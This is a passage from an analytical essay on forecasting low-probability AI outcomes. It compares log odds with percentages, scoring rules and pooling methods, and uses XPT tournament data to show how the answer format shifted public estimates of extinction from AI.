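However, the later failures must be tested in the conditions that the earlier ones create. An engineer may find that a backup system fails 10% of the time in ordinary tests, but whatever broke the main system may also have damaged the backup. If three failures each have a 10% chance and are independent, the chance of an accident that requires all three is 0.1%. If the second and third each have a 50% chance once the first has happened, it is 2.5%, or twenty-five times as high. More testing can reduce this problem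 for failures that an AI company can stage. Nobody can yet run such a test for loss of control over a superintelligent AI, so this reply does little to answer the Princeton researchers' main case.

#### A decision needs some number

A government has to decide whether to buy a precaution even if nobody has estimated the risk. If the precaution breaks even at a 0.2% risk, a government that declines it is acting as if the risk is lower than that. One reader of the Princeton researchers' essay argued similarly that uncertainty "cuts both ways". If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how the researchers can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it. The researchers recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why the policies shouldn't also have to help if it is high.

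A rough estimate is often enough. The XPT medians for extinction from AI by 2100, 0.38% and 3%, are both above 0.2%, so they support the same choice about that precaution. This doesn't help if both groups are wrong, and the Princeton researchers suspect that both estimates are too high.

Goodwin and Wright agree that a reliable probability is useful for a decision even if it is very low, and warn that an unreliable one can lead people to spend the wrong amount. When there is no reliable figure, they suggest protecting the organization against the event or finding ways to challenge the organization's assumptions. Protection costs money, though, and deciding how much to buy again requires judging how likely the event is.

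The strongest answer to this reply is political. An individual can act on a best guess, but a government that uses one to restrict other people has to persuade them to accept it. This answer depends on the first premise, about what governments owe their citizens, which forecasting data would not settle.

#### Ordinary milestones and unprecedented events

The lack of precedents is a serious problem for extinction forecasts but much less of one for forecasts of benchmark scores, because a benchmark usually has a series of earlier scores. The Princeton researchers accept this. They think AI milestones are worth forecasting, and that a good record on past milestones is evidence of skill on future ones. But they worry that milestones are defined either vaguely or too narrowly to matter. They agreed with a 96% forecast on Metaculus that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but only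 because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams.

Some AI milestones are rare events too, such as one with a 0.5% chance of arriving by its deadline. Checking a probability that small takes the same number of outcomes whether the event is a benchmark score or a catastrophe. But forecasters can ask about many milestones and see the results within a few years, although shared causes reduce what they learn from each result.

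No one yet knows whether skill at forecasting milestones carries over to unprecedented events. The Forecasting Research Institute compared XPT participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. More and less accurate forecasters therefore gave similar estimates of extinction risk, so knowing who was more accurate gave no reason to raise or lower the estimate.

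## The argument for log odds in tail forecasts of AI progress

Outcomes will rarely show whether an AI milestone had a 1% or a 0.1% chance, and reporting 1% when the chance is 0.1% worsens the expected log score by only 0.0067 nats. The case for separating the two therefore has to rest on how people use forecasts. They revise them when news arrives, use them to decide on precautions, pool them with other forecasts, and argue about how far apart two forecasters are. The argument for log odds is that all of these uses depend on ratios when probabilities are small, and that log odds represent ratios as distances.

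### Evidence adds the same amount everywhere

Bayes' rule gives the effect of new evidence on a forecast:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the evidence is if the milestone is coming than if it isn't. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so evidence with a ratio of ten adds 2.30 to the log odds wherever the forecast started:

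| Before | After | Change in percentage points | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.9 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 9.2% | 8.2 | 2.30 |
| 50% | 90.9% | 40.9 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 | 2.30 |

Neyman uses the top row as a medical example. One person in a thousand has a disease, and a test is ten times as likely to come up positive for people who have it as for people who don't. A positive result raises the probability to about 1%, which is still low, but the test was as informative as one that raised the probability from 50% to 91%.

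The XPT's organizers asked participants afterwards to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. According to Hadshar, this raised the superforecasters' median probability of human extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts moved five times as far in percentage points. But the superforecasters' odds rose by a factor of 4.5 and the experts' by only 3.1, so in log odds it was the superforecasters who treated AGI as the stronger evidence of danger. (The comparison is rough, since the follow-up question defined extinction more loosely than the original.)

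The objection is that a scale suited to updating need not suit reporting. Anyone can convert 0.1% to odds, multiply, and convert back, so writing it as a percentage loses no information. Rounding does lose information. A forecast rounded to 0% stays there whatever the evidence, because zero times anything is zero. Raising 0.1% to a floor of 1% multiplies the odds by about ten, and that error persists through every later update. After evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100, a forecast of 0.1% rises to about 9%, while a forecast of 1% rises to about 50%.

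If 0.1% was right, though, evidence that strong can turn up at most about 1.1% of the time, because more common evidence could not raise the probability as high as 9%. More generally, if both readers interpret the evidence correctly, the expected log loss from having started too high never exceeds the original 0.0067 nats. Updating is therefore no reason to give the rounding error more weight than it already has in the log score.

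Adding log odds also has a practical limit, because it works for several pieces of evidence only if they are independent given the outcome. Neyman points out that if one test tends to give a false positive whenever another does, treating them as independent gives too high a probability. The same problem arises when two AI benchmark scores jump because of the same new training method. Counting each jump as tenfold evidence would raise a forecast from 0.1% to 9%, when the right answer might be nearer 1%.

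### Precautions against small risks

As with the £500 million accident, a decision can depend on a probability below 1%. If a precaution costs £1 and prevents a £1,000 loss, it is worth taking when the probability of that loss is above 0.1%. The precaution is therefore justified at 0.5% but not at 0.05%, and a forecaster who says "under 1%" doesn't distinguish between the two.

However, one buyer isn't enough to justify a scale. This buyer only needs to know whether the probability is above or below 0.1%, and would make the same choice at 0.01% as at 0.05%. A general argument for log odds has to consider many buyers with different thresholds.

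In 1989, the statistician Mark Schervish showed that, under some technical conditions, every proper scoring rule is a weighted average of the losses from simple decisions, each with its own threshold. The rules differ only in how much weight they give each threshold. His result generalizes one that *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces to Shuford and colleagues in 1966. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) derives the weights already used to compare buyers facing different prices: equal for the Brier score, and proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)) for the log score, where t is the threshold. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) notes that the log score's weights amount to spreading the thresholds evenly in log odds.

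The log score doesn't favor equal steps in log odds because it treats the size of the harm as fixed and the price of the precaution as variable.

#### Fixed harm and fixed cost

Let p be the true probability and q the reported one. A buyer who trusts q makes the wrong choice only if their threshold t lies between p and q. How much that wastes depends on what the buyers have in common:

- **Fixed harm.** Every buyer faces a harm of 1, so the precaution costs t. The wrong choice wastes |t − p| on average.
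- **Fixed cost.** Every precaution costs 1, so the harm it prevents is 1/t. Buying saves p/t on average, and the wrong choice wastes |t − p|/t.

Now spread the thresholds evenly in log terms, with as many between 0.1% and 1% as between 1% and 10%. This gives a small interval dt the weight dt/t. Adding up the losses between p and q gives

fixed harm: ∫ (t − p)/t dt = q − p − p ln(q/p) ≈ (q − p)² / (2p)

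fixed cost: ∫ (t − p)/t² dt = ln(q/p) + p/q − 1 ≈ ½ × ((q − p)/p)²

The fixed-cost loss is about half the squared relative error, and its exact value depends only on the ratio q/p. Reporting a probability 20% too high therefore causes the same loss at 0.01% as at 10%. To minimize the largest rounding loss, neighboring values on the scale should differ by the same ratio, which for small probabilities means equal steps in log odds.

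The fixed-harm loss is the log score's loss near zero. It has an extra factor of p, so the same relative error matters less and less as the probability falls. The table compares three tenfold exaggerations, using the exact log loss:

| True probability | Reported | Log loss, in nats (fixed harm) | Fixed-cost loss, in precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.0007 | 1.40 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.0067 | 1.40 |
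| 1% | 10% | 0.071 | 1.40 |

The columns use different units, so figures can be compared only within a column. The half-squared formula holds only for small errors. For a tenfold exaggeration, it would give a loss of about 40 instead of 1.40. The loss is 6.70 for reporting a tenth of the true probability and infinite for reporting 0%, because a buyer who trusts a 0% forecast never takes a precaution, however large the harm.

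These formulas apply only to low probabilities. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) uses penalties that work at both ends of the scale. At a threshold t, the penalty is 1/t for failing to act when the event happens and 1/(1 − t) for acting when it doesn't. At a threshold of 0.1%, these penalties are 1,000 and 1.001, almost the same as in the precaution example. Combining them with thresholds spread evenly in log odds gives a loss of about half the squared error in log odds, whether the forecast is near 0%, 50% or 100%. Equal steps in log odds are therefore the right spacing for a user with those penalties and thresholds.

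#### Who has a fixed cost?

Suppose a safety team at an AI company spends £1 million on each review, and the threats it could review would cause anywhere from £10 million to £10 billion of damage. The team has to decide which threats are likely enough to justify the cost.

A government deciding how much to spend on preventing human extinction faces a fixed harm and precautions that range from cheap to ruinously expensive. The log score's weights suit that government better, so the decision argument for equal log-odds steps is weaker for extinction than for a varied list of smaller threats.

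An organizer could design a score around fixed costs. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) notes that a score remains strictly proper if its weights cover every threshold, and that moving weight towards low thresholds changes only which mistakes it penalizes. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) recommends uneven weights when doctors know which thresholds matter. But a fixed-cost score would be very noisy near zero. If someone said 0.1%, their score would differ by 1,000 depending on whether the event happened, compared with 6.9 under the log score, so a single surprise could decide a tournament.

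A more basic objection is that many decisions about AI milestones depend on probabilities between 20% and 80%. The research group, for example, changes its plans only if a milestone is more likely than not. If every threshold lies between 20% and 80%, confusing 0.1% with 1% changes no decision. Reporting 35% as 50%, which the eleven-value log-odds scale could force a forecaster to do, would cause an average loss equal to 1.9% of the harm at stake, if the harm is fixed and the thresholds are evenly spread over that range. Those users would be better off with tenths.

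### Pooling forecasts

If one forecaster gives a milestone a 0.1% chance and another gives it 10%, the ordinary average is 5.05%. Averaging their log odds and converting back gives 1.04%. The ordinary average hardly depends on the lower forecast, and would still be 5.00% if that forecast were one in a million. On the log-odds scale, a move from 0.1% to 1% is about as large as one from 1% to 10%.

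Neither is right in general. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, derive the correct rule from the reason why two forecasts differ. Applied to 0.1% and 10%, some of their cases give:

| Why the forecasts differ | Correct rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| They answer two equally likely readings of the question | Average the probabilities | 5.05% |
| Both started from 50% and doubled the log odds that their independent evidence justified | Average the log odds | 1.04% |
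| Both started from 50% and used independent evidence correctly | Multiply the odds | 0.011% |
| Both started from 1% and used independent evidence correctly | Multiply the odds, then divide by the starting odds | 1.09% |

The first row covers ambiguous questions. Tammet and colleagues imagine a claim about "Cambridge" that has a 30% chance of being true if it refers to the English city and 80% if it refers to the one in Massachusetts. If each city is equally likely to be meant, the probability is 55%. Mayland warned that AI questions can be ambiguous in the same way. The second row describes a kind of overconfidence, in which someone gives odds of 16 to 1 when their evidence justifies 4 to 1.

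The largest result in the table is about 450 times the smallest. The buyer with a threshold of 0.1% would take the precaution in three of the four cases. At a threshold of 50%, the choice of rule matters much less. Tammet and colleagues prove that, for any two forecasts, averaging probabilities, averaging log odds and multiplying odds all give results on the same side of 50%.

#### Neyman's link between scores and pools

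Neyman matches each proper scoring rule with the pooling method whose forecast guarantees the largest improvement in score over picking a forecaster at random, whatever the outcome. The matching method is averaging the probabilities for the Brier score and averaging the log odds for the log score.

In the example, if the event happens, the forecasts of 0.1% and 10% have log scores of 6.91 and 2.30, which average 4.61. The 1.04% pool scores 4.56, an improvement of 0.043, and the improvement is the same if the event doesn't happen. The ordinary average of 5.05% improves the log score by 1.62 if the event happens but by only 0.0014 if it doesn't, so its guaranteed improvement is much smaller. Under the Brier score, the 5.05% pool gives the same improvement either way, 0.00245.

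Someone who has already chosen the log score has a reason to pool forecasts in log odds, because doing so carries a worst-case guarantee. But that guarantee doesn't show which pool is closer to the truth. If such events happen 5% of the time, the pooled forecast of 5.05% has the better expected log score.

#### Correcting forecasts in log odds

Log odds also make it convenient to correct a forecaster's habits. Tammet and colleagues cite studies in which "extremizing", which means multiplying a group's average log odds by a number above 1, improved its tournament scores. The method has a large effect in the tails, where a factor of 1.5 moves a forecast of 1.04% to 0.11%, while the same factor moves 60% only to 65%.

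Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, describes an AI forecasting system that uses log odds twice. It runs a language model five times on each question and averages the answers in log odds. It then recalibrates the result by Platt scaling:

corrected log odds = a × original log odds + b

The system estimates a and b from other questions whose outcomes are known. For example, if a is 0.8 and b is zero, 60% becomes 58% and 0.1% becomes 0.4%. If nearly all of a source's events are rare, a single correction for every question can pull its good extreme forecasts too far towards 50%, so Murphy lets b vary by source.

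In a test on 400 past questions, averaging in log odds beat averaging probabilities by only 0.2 points on a 100-point index, a difference that was not statistically significant. Recalibration made no significant difference to the main system either. However, the index comes from the Brier score, which barely changes when a forecast moves from 0.1% to 1%. The test is therefore poor evidence about whether log odds help with tail forecasts.

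#### One careless number

One very low forecast can substantially lower a log-odds average. If nine people say 1% and a tenth person says one in a million, the log-odds average is 0.40%, while the ordinary average is 0.90%. If the tenth person says 0%, the log-odds average is also 0%, whatever the others say.

Even experienced forecasters can give a probability of zero. Figures in the comments on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* show that the lowest superforecaster answer for AI extinction by 2030 was 0 at every stage of the tournament. It isn't clear whether that person meant zero or an extremely small probability, but a log-odds average can't include a zero without a rule for replacing it, and the result depends heavily on that rule.

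Ordinary averages have the opposite weakness, because a single high answer can dominate them. The highest superforecaster answer in the first stage was 21.9%. If 99 people say 0.0001% and one says 21.9%, the ordinary average is 0.22%, more than 2,000 times what the other 99 said. The log-odds average is 0.00011%.

The median avoids both problems. It is also the same on every scale if the number of forecasters is odd, because converting probabilities to log odds doesn't change their order. The XPT's headline figures are medians, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median was more accurate than individual participants on the resolved questions, by about one standard deviation. An organizer can therefore use medians without choosing between the two averages, which weakens the pooling argument for log odds. But the median ignores how far the other forecasts are from the middle,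 even when they come from people with better information.

### How far apart are 0.38% and 3%?

The XPT medians for human extinction from AI by 2100 were 0.38% among 88 superforecasters and 3% among 29 AI experts. The difference is 2.6 percentage points, the same as the gap between 40% and 42.6%, which most people would hardly call a disagreement. In log odds, the first gap is 2.1 and the second is 0.11.

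The choice of scale also changes which disagreement looks largest:

| AI extinction by | Superforecasters | AI experts | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.02 | 5.3 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 1.07 | 3.6 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 2.62 | 2.1 |

The gap between the groups' forecasts is small for 2030 and grows with later deadlines when measured in percentage points, but it is largest for 2030 and then shrinks when measured in log odds.

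The choice of scale also affects comparisons between subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI risk, in percentage points, and closest on nuclear war. According to a reader's comment on the announcement, the median forecasts of nuclear extinction by 2100 were 0.074% among superforecasters and 0.55% among nuclear experts. That gap is 0.5 percentage points, much smaller than the one for AI, but in log odds it is 2.0, almost the same as for AI. On both subjects, the experts gave odds seven or eight times as high as the superforecasters did.

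The better measure depends on the purpose of the comparison. Log odds measure how much evidence it would take to move one group to the other's position. Going from 0.38% to 3% takes evidence about eight times more likely if AI is going to cause extinction than if it isn't, while going from 40% to 42.6% takes evidence only 1.1 times more likely. Percentage points measure the difference in expected harm, so they are the better choice for comparing forecasts by expected deaths. With eight billion people at risk, a difference of 2.6 points is about 210 million expected deaths anywhere on the scale.

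Large gaps in log odds can also be unreliable. The gap of 5.3 for 2030 depends on the superforecasters having chosen one in a million for something they considered practically impossible. One in a hundred thousand would have expressed much the same attitude and reduced the gap to 3.0. The wording of a question can shift such answers by even more.

The gap also depends on which forecasters are included. For the fifth of each group that best predicted other participants' forecasts, Hadshar reports medians for 2100 of 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts. This halves the gap to 1.0, though the subset included only five AI experts.

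A large gap also doesn't necessarily lead to different choices. The organizers asked participants three questions about dividing money or researchers among catastrophic risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time, except that superforecasters put nuclear risk first when dividing $50 billion in a hypothetical world where nobody was already spending on these risks.

### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

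The strongest objection to very small probabilities is that they assume the forecaster's reasoning is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which puts a catastrophe at one in a billion gives the probability only if its argument has no serious flaw. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. The overall probability is

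P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a million, has a 1% chance of being wrong, and leaves a 1% risk if it is wrong. Then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

or about one in ten thousand. That is a hundred times the argument's own figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the catastrophe happened, the explanation would almost certainly be that the argument was wrong, not that a one-in-a-million event had occurred. Refining the calculation from one in a million to one in ten million would barely change the total.

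A 1% chance of error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. They regard this as a lower bound, because many flawed papers are never retracted. Simple slips are common too. Hospital studies suggest that 1–2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error, and a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in about 11% of their statistical results.

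Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three. The background theory may be inadequate, the model built from it may leave out something important, or the calculation may contain a mistake. The argument holds only if all three are good enough:

P(A) = P(theory) × P(model, given the theory) × P(calculation)

Suppose someone argues that an AI milestone is almost impossible by 2028 because training a capable enough system would cost too much. The theory is that capability depends on computing power, the model projects how fast costs will fall, and the calculation combines the two. If the theory, model and calculation have 95%, 90% and 99% chances of being adequate, the whole argument has about a 15% chance of failing. If the milestone has a 10% chance when the argument fails, that possibility adds 1.5 percentage points to the forecast. Even if the argument put the milestone's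 chance at one in a million, the forecast would still be about 1.5%.

#### Replies to the objection

Ord and colleagues argue that uncertainty is generally as likely to lower a probability as to raise it, but that near zero it is more likely to raise it, because almost any alternative figure is higher. Near 100%, uncertainty is more likely to lower the probability. For example, suppose an argument gives a milestone a 99.9% probability but has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the milestone's probability would be 50% in that case, its overall probability is only 99.4%.

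This reply depends on the risk that remains if the argument fails, which is often the hardest number to estimate. In the one-in-a-million example, a remaining risk of 0.01% instead of 1% would give an overall probability of only two in a million. The remaining risk can be low because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. For example, AI probably won't cause extinction by Friday, even if someone gives a bad reason for thinking so.

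Every argument has some chance of being wrong, but Ord and colleagues answer that adding a second, independent argument helps. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of failing, both fail only once in 10,000 times. If the risk is 1% when both fail, the overall probability falls from one in 10,000 to about two in a million. But the arguments need to be independent. If the second fails half the time when the first does, perhaps because both assume that computing costs will keep following the same trend, the probability is still about one in 20,000.

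#### What remains of the scale

Allowing for error compresses the lower end of the scale. The table shows how, first for a reliable argument (a 1% chance of being wrong and a 1% risk if it is) and then for the less reliable one about training costs:

| Probability if the argument is sound | Reliable argument | Less reliable argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 1.5% |
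| 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1.5% |

With the reliable argument, the difference between 1% and 0.1% is almost unchanged, and only values below about 0.01% merge. With the less reliable one, every value below 1% ends up within a fraction of a percentage point of 1.5%, so whole percentages are enough. Whether log odds are worth using for a tail forecast therefore depends on how reliable the forecaster's argument is.

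Some AI questions have rules that can support very low probabilities. If the Clay Institute keeps to its two-year wait, OpenAI's proof from September 2026 can't earn recognition by the end of 2027. Ord and colleagues treat a claim that X is impossible as setting P(X | A), the probability of X if the argument A is sound, to zero. P(X) is still above zero because the argument may be unsound. If there is a 2% chance that the institute or the question's judges depart from the rule, and a 10% chance of a "yes" if they do, the forecast should be 0.2%, which can't be expressed in tenths or whole percentages.

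Forecasts of extinction from AI have no such rule behind them. Someone who admits a 1% chance that their reasoning is wrong can give the superforecasters' 0.0001% for 2030 only if they put the risk below 0.01% even when that reasoning is wrong. Physicists have given much lower probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the particle physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference on catastrophic risks. In log odds, 10⁻⁴⁰ is −92, compared with −13.8 for one in a million. A log-odds scale can express such numbers, but the chance of a mistake in the argument is so much larger that the difference between −92 and −13.8 is meaningless.

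The objection applies more to extremely small numbers than to log odds. Whole percentages can't even record a correction from one in a million to one in ten thousand, since both round to 0%. The difference matters only when the stakes are high, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. For example, an extra one-in-a-million chance is worth investigating if the risk is a billion deaths, but not if it is a house fire.

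## How the answer format changes the number people give

When probabilities are near zero, the answer format can change people's forecasts far more than rounding does. In a survey that FRI ran alongside the XPT, one sample of the public put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% in one format and at 1 in 15 million in another.

### One sample, two formats

FRI surveyed 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They came largely from the UK and the US and answered a subset of the tournament's questions, according to a post that Bridget Williams wrote with FRI. In the first round they gave percentages, and their median for human extinction by 2100 was 5%, between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%. Their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%, again between the two groups. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters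 and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, FRI's research director, recalled that he first wondered whether FRI could have just asked random people on the internet.

FRI then went back to the same sample with a different version of the questions. It showed people ten events with their probabilities, including these three:

- **1 in 2:** a fair coin lands on tails.
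- **1 in 300,000:** a person dies from lightning at some point in their life.
- **1 in 10,000,000:** a random newborn becomes US president.

It asked them to fill in a value for X so that there was a "1-in-X" chance of human extinction by 2100, and did the same for other risks. The medians were:

| Extinction by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples |
|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
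| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The first estimate fell by a factor of 750,000. The second, for AI, fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. That is a change of 13.3 in log odds, more than six times the gap between the superforecasters and the AI experts on the same question. With eight billion people at risk, a 2% chance means 160 million expected deaths, while 1 in 30 million means about 270. A government would buy a precaution that breaks even at a 0.2% chance if it trusted the 2% estimate, but not if it trusted the 1 in 30 million estimate.

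The format had much less effect on how the risks compared. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes when people answered in percentages, and half of it in the second format. These are ratios of medians, so they may not describe any one person. Still, the respondents seem to have had a rough idea of how AI compares with other dangers, but little idea of how large any of them is.

Surveys that ask for percentages can also produce different results. The research organization Rethink Priorities had earlier asked people in the US about extinction from AI by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was around 15%, compared with 2% in the XPT sample.

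The smaller numbers are not necessarily better. In the XPT, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.074%, and from natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes, at roughly a tenth of that, or about 1 in 14,000. That figure for natural causes alone is a thousand times the public's second estimate for all causes together, which was 1 in 15 million. The superforecasters' figure may also be too high, but it would have to be a thousand times too high for the public's to be right.

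### Odds or examples?

The Forecasting Research Institute changed the answer format and the examples that came with it at the same time. Readers of its announcement disagreed about which change had mattered more.

The argument for the odds format is that people usually see odds used for remote events, such as winning a lottery, and percentages used for elections and other events with probabilities between 5% and 95%. One reader suspected that many people only want to say that extinction from AI is possible but extremely unlikely. To them, 0.1% sounds low enough to express that, but 1 in 1,000 sounds high, so when asked for odds of "1 in X" they choose a larger X.

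Another reader thought the long list of unlikely events was the more obvious cause. Karger describes a later test that supports this: FRI repeated the survey without the lowest examples, and several people chose the lowest probability left on the list. The original medians of 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million look similar, since both are a little below the chance of a newborn becoming president. But "several people" is too vague to show how much of the drop came from the examples.

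Karger says the respondents who gave those answers may be badly calibrated, or may be trying to say that the risk is very low. If they only mean "lower than everything else here", their answer depends on what else is on the list, so it would be wrong to multiply it by eight billion and call the result expected deaths.

Asking twice could itself have changed the answers. People who had already said 5%, and then saw a list of tiny probabilities and the same question again, might reasonably have taken this as a hint that 5% was too high.

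An experiment could separate these explanations by assigning people at random to four groups and asking each person once. The table shows the four groups, with FRI's two medians for AI in the cells they most resemble:

| | No very unlikely examples | Very unlikely examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as a percentage | 2% | missing |
| Answer as "1 in X" | missing | 1 in 30 million |

A reader of the announcement proposed examples for the two missing groups. People answering in percentages would see the coin at 50%, lightning at 0.0003% and the presidency at 0.00001%. Those answering as "1 in X" would see only fairly common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6), two of ten people sharing a birthday (1 in 9) and dying in a car accident (1 in 100).

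If the examples caused the drop, the percentage group with unlikely examples should give answers close to 1 in 30 million, and the odds group with common examples should stay near 2%. If the format caused it, the results should be reversed. Both could matter, and the effect of one could depend on the other. For instance, unlikely examples might have little effect on people who would have to type four zeros after a decimal point to match them.

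The experiment wouldn't need many people. If answers within a group typically differ from the group's average by a factor of a thousand, on a logarithmic scale, about 140 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a tenfold difference between two groups. FRI's 912 graduates could have filled four groups of 228.

### Would experts and superforecasters change their answers as much?

An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied to the readers that the format had probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public. Most of the experts had thought about these risks before, so the question influenced their answers less. Superforecasters are used to working with probabilities, so a switch from percentages to odds should be less likely to mislead them.

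The reader who had raised the problem agreed but thought "less" could still be a lot. If the format shifts the public's answers by six orders of magnitude, it might shift the experts' by four and the superforecasters' by three. The experts' 3% for extinction from AI by 2100 would then become 1 in 330,000, and the superforecasters' 0.38% would become 1 in 260,000. These shifts are only guesses, but they would nearly erase the disagreement that the two groups spent four months of the tournament trying to resolve. A difference in sensitivity to the format could account for part of that disagreement.

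Superforecasters can give tiny answers in percentages. Their median for extinction from AI by 2030 was one in a million, and their highest answer for 2100 was about 100 billion times their lowest answer above zero. Someone who has already answered one in a billion doesn't need a list of examples to think of small numbers. But the headline figure for 2100 is a median, so it depends on the forecasters in the middle, who answered around 0.4%, and a new format might well change their answers.

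The public's first answers, given in percentages, were very close to those of the experts and superforecasters. Nothing in them showed that the same people would later give a number 600,000 times lower. Karger says anyone who relies on the tournament's 0.3% or 3% should therefore be cautious. But the experts' answers weren't necessarily as unstable, since two groups can give similar numbers for different reasons.

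The public sample was also much less accurate than the XPT participants on the questions that have since resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, comparable to the 3rd percentile. This is a reason not to treat the public as a stand-in for the participants, but people who are good at forecasting benchmark scores or hydrogen prices might still give different numbers when the answer format changes.

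In a 1948 experiment, Preston and Baratta found that people treated low probabilities as higher than they were and high probabilities as lower. University staff in mathematics, statistics and psychology, most of them professors, showed the same pattern, so mathematical training doesn't seem to be enough to prevent it.

The tournament's background material on AI risk may have anchored the experts too. It listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. The AI experts' median was 6% in the first, private stage and later fell to 3%. One participant, who had put the risk at 22%, suspected that many others took the 10% in the material as the most pessimistic respectable view and didn't want to go above it. But the experts might have said about 5% without the list, because they knew the same arguments as the people who made the earlier estimates.

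Incentives did little to stop the format from changing people's answers. FRI's headline extinction figures are the participants' own beliefs, which it did not reward for accuracy. It did reward other predictions through reciprocal scoring, but even those would shift if participants expected each other to respond to the format.

When the interview came out in September 2024, FRI had not yet tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. Karger cited Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, as an example of an intelligent person who may be poorly calibrated. On a New York Times podcast, she said that she had to be an optimist and put the probability that AI would cause human extinction at about 15%. Karger took her answer to suggest that "low" can mean very different numbers to different people.

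### What odds and magnified scales do

In 1966, Phillips and Edwards asked people to judge which of several bags a series of poker chips had been drawn from, and compared answers given as probabilities, odds and log odds. People generally changed their estimates less than Bayes' rule requires, but the shortfall was smaller when they answered in odds.

The scale might matter because it affects how strong evidence looks. Suppose someone draws chips from one of two equally likely bags, one with 70% red chips and the other with 30%. Once they have drawn four more red chips than other chips, the probability that they are drawing from the first bag is 96.7%. Drawing another four red chips raises it to 99.9%. Those four are as strong evidence as the first four, but on a percentage scale they seem to add almost nothing.

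Anyone can calculate the right answer to the bag problems, and people's estimates were too cautious, so a scale that drew out more extreme estimates made them more accurate. On other tasks, people are too confident. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found in 1977 that when people gave extreme odds that their answers to factual questions were right, they were wrong far more often than those odds implied.

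A scale that allows more extreme probabilities worsens the scores of overconfident forecasters. Suppose someone is right 95% of the time when they claim odds of 1,000 to 1. Their average log score on those answers is 0.35, where lower is better. A percentage scale that stopped them at 99% would have reduced it to 0.24, close to the 0.20 they would get by answering 95%, their best possible answer. The percentage scale would have removed most of the avoidable loss even if their judgment hadn't improved.

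Surveyors can let people give very small probabilities without switching to odds by magnifying the bottom of a percentage scale. In 2000, Woloshin and colleagues designed such a scale, a line from 0% to 100% with an enlarged section for probabilities below 1%. A person who believes 0.1% can mark it without writing decimals or thinking in terms of "1 in X", which is easy to get backwards because a larger X means a smaller risk. But the enlarged section also draws attention to probabilities below 1%, much as a list of unlikely events does, so people who have no particular number in mind may put their mark there.

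#### Distortion in log odds

Zhang and Maloney's 2012 work on how people distort probabilities could look like an argument for asking in log odds. They describe the distortion as a straight line on that scale:

stated log odds = γ × true log odds + (1 − γ) × log odds of p₀

The slope γ is how strongly the stated probability responds to the true one, and p₀ is the probability at which the two agree. When γ is below 1, people overstate probabilities below p₀ and understate those above it, as in Preston and Baratta's results. With a slope of 0.6 and a crossing point of 50%, for example:

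| True probability | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 50% |

A tenfold difference between small probabilities shrinks to about a fourfold one. Someone who knew the slope and the crossing point could undo the distortion with the same kind of straight line that Platt scaling uses in Murphy's AI forecasting system.

That is a reason to analyze answers in log odds, but the formula only describes how stated probabilities relate to true ones. It doesn't show that people would give better answers if asked for them on a log-odds scale. The correction is also very sensitive to the slope near zero. If someone says 0.1%, the corrected probability is 0.001% with a slope of 0.6 and 0.018% with a slope of 0.8, about eighteen times as high. The slope and crossing point vary between people and tasks, so a surveyor can't take them from an experiment on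 something else.

This kind of distortion also can't easily explain the XPT survey. If the graduates really believed that the chance of extinction from AI was 1 in 30 million and distortion turned this into 2%, the slope would have to be about 0.23, assuming a crossing point of 50%. The same people would then describe a 10% chance as 38% and a 90% chance as 62%, so they would struggle with everyday probabilities such as those in weather forecasts. More likely, they had no stable number in mind and came up with a new one for each version of the question.

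### Testing formats on known risks

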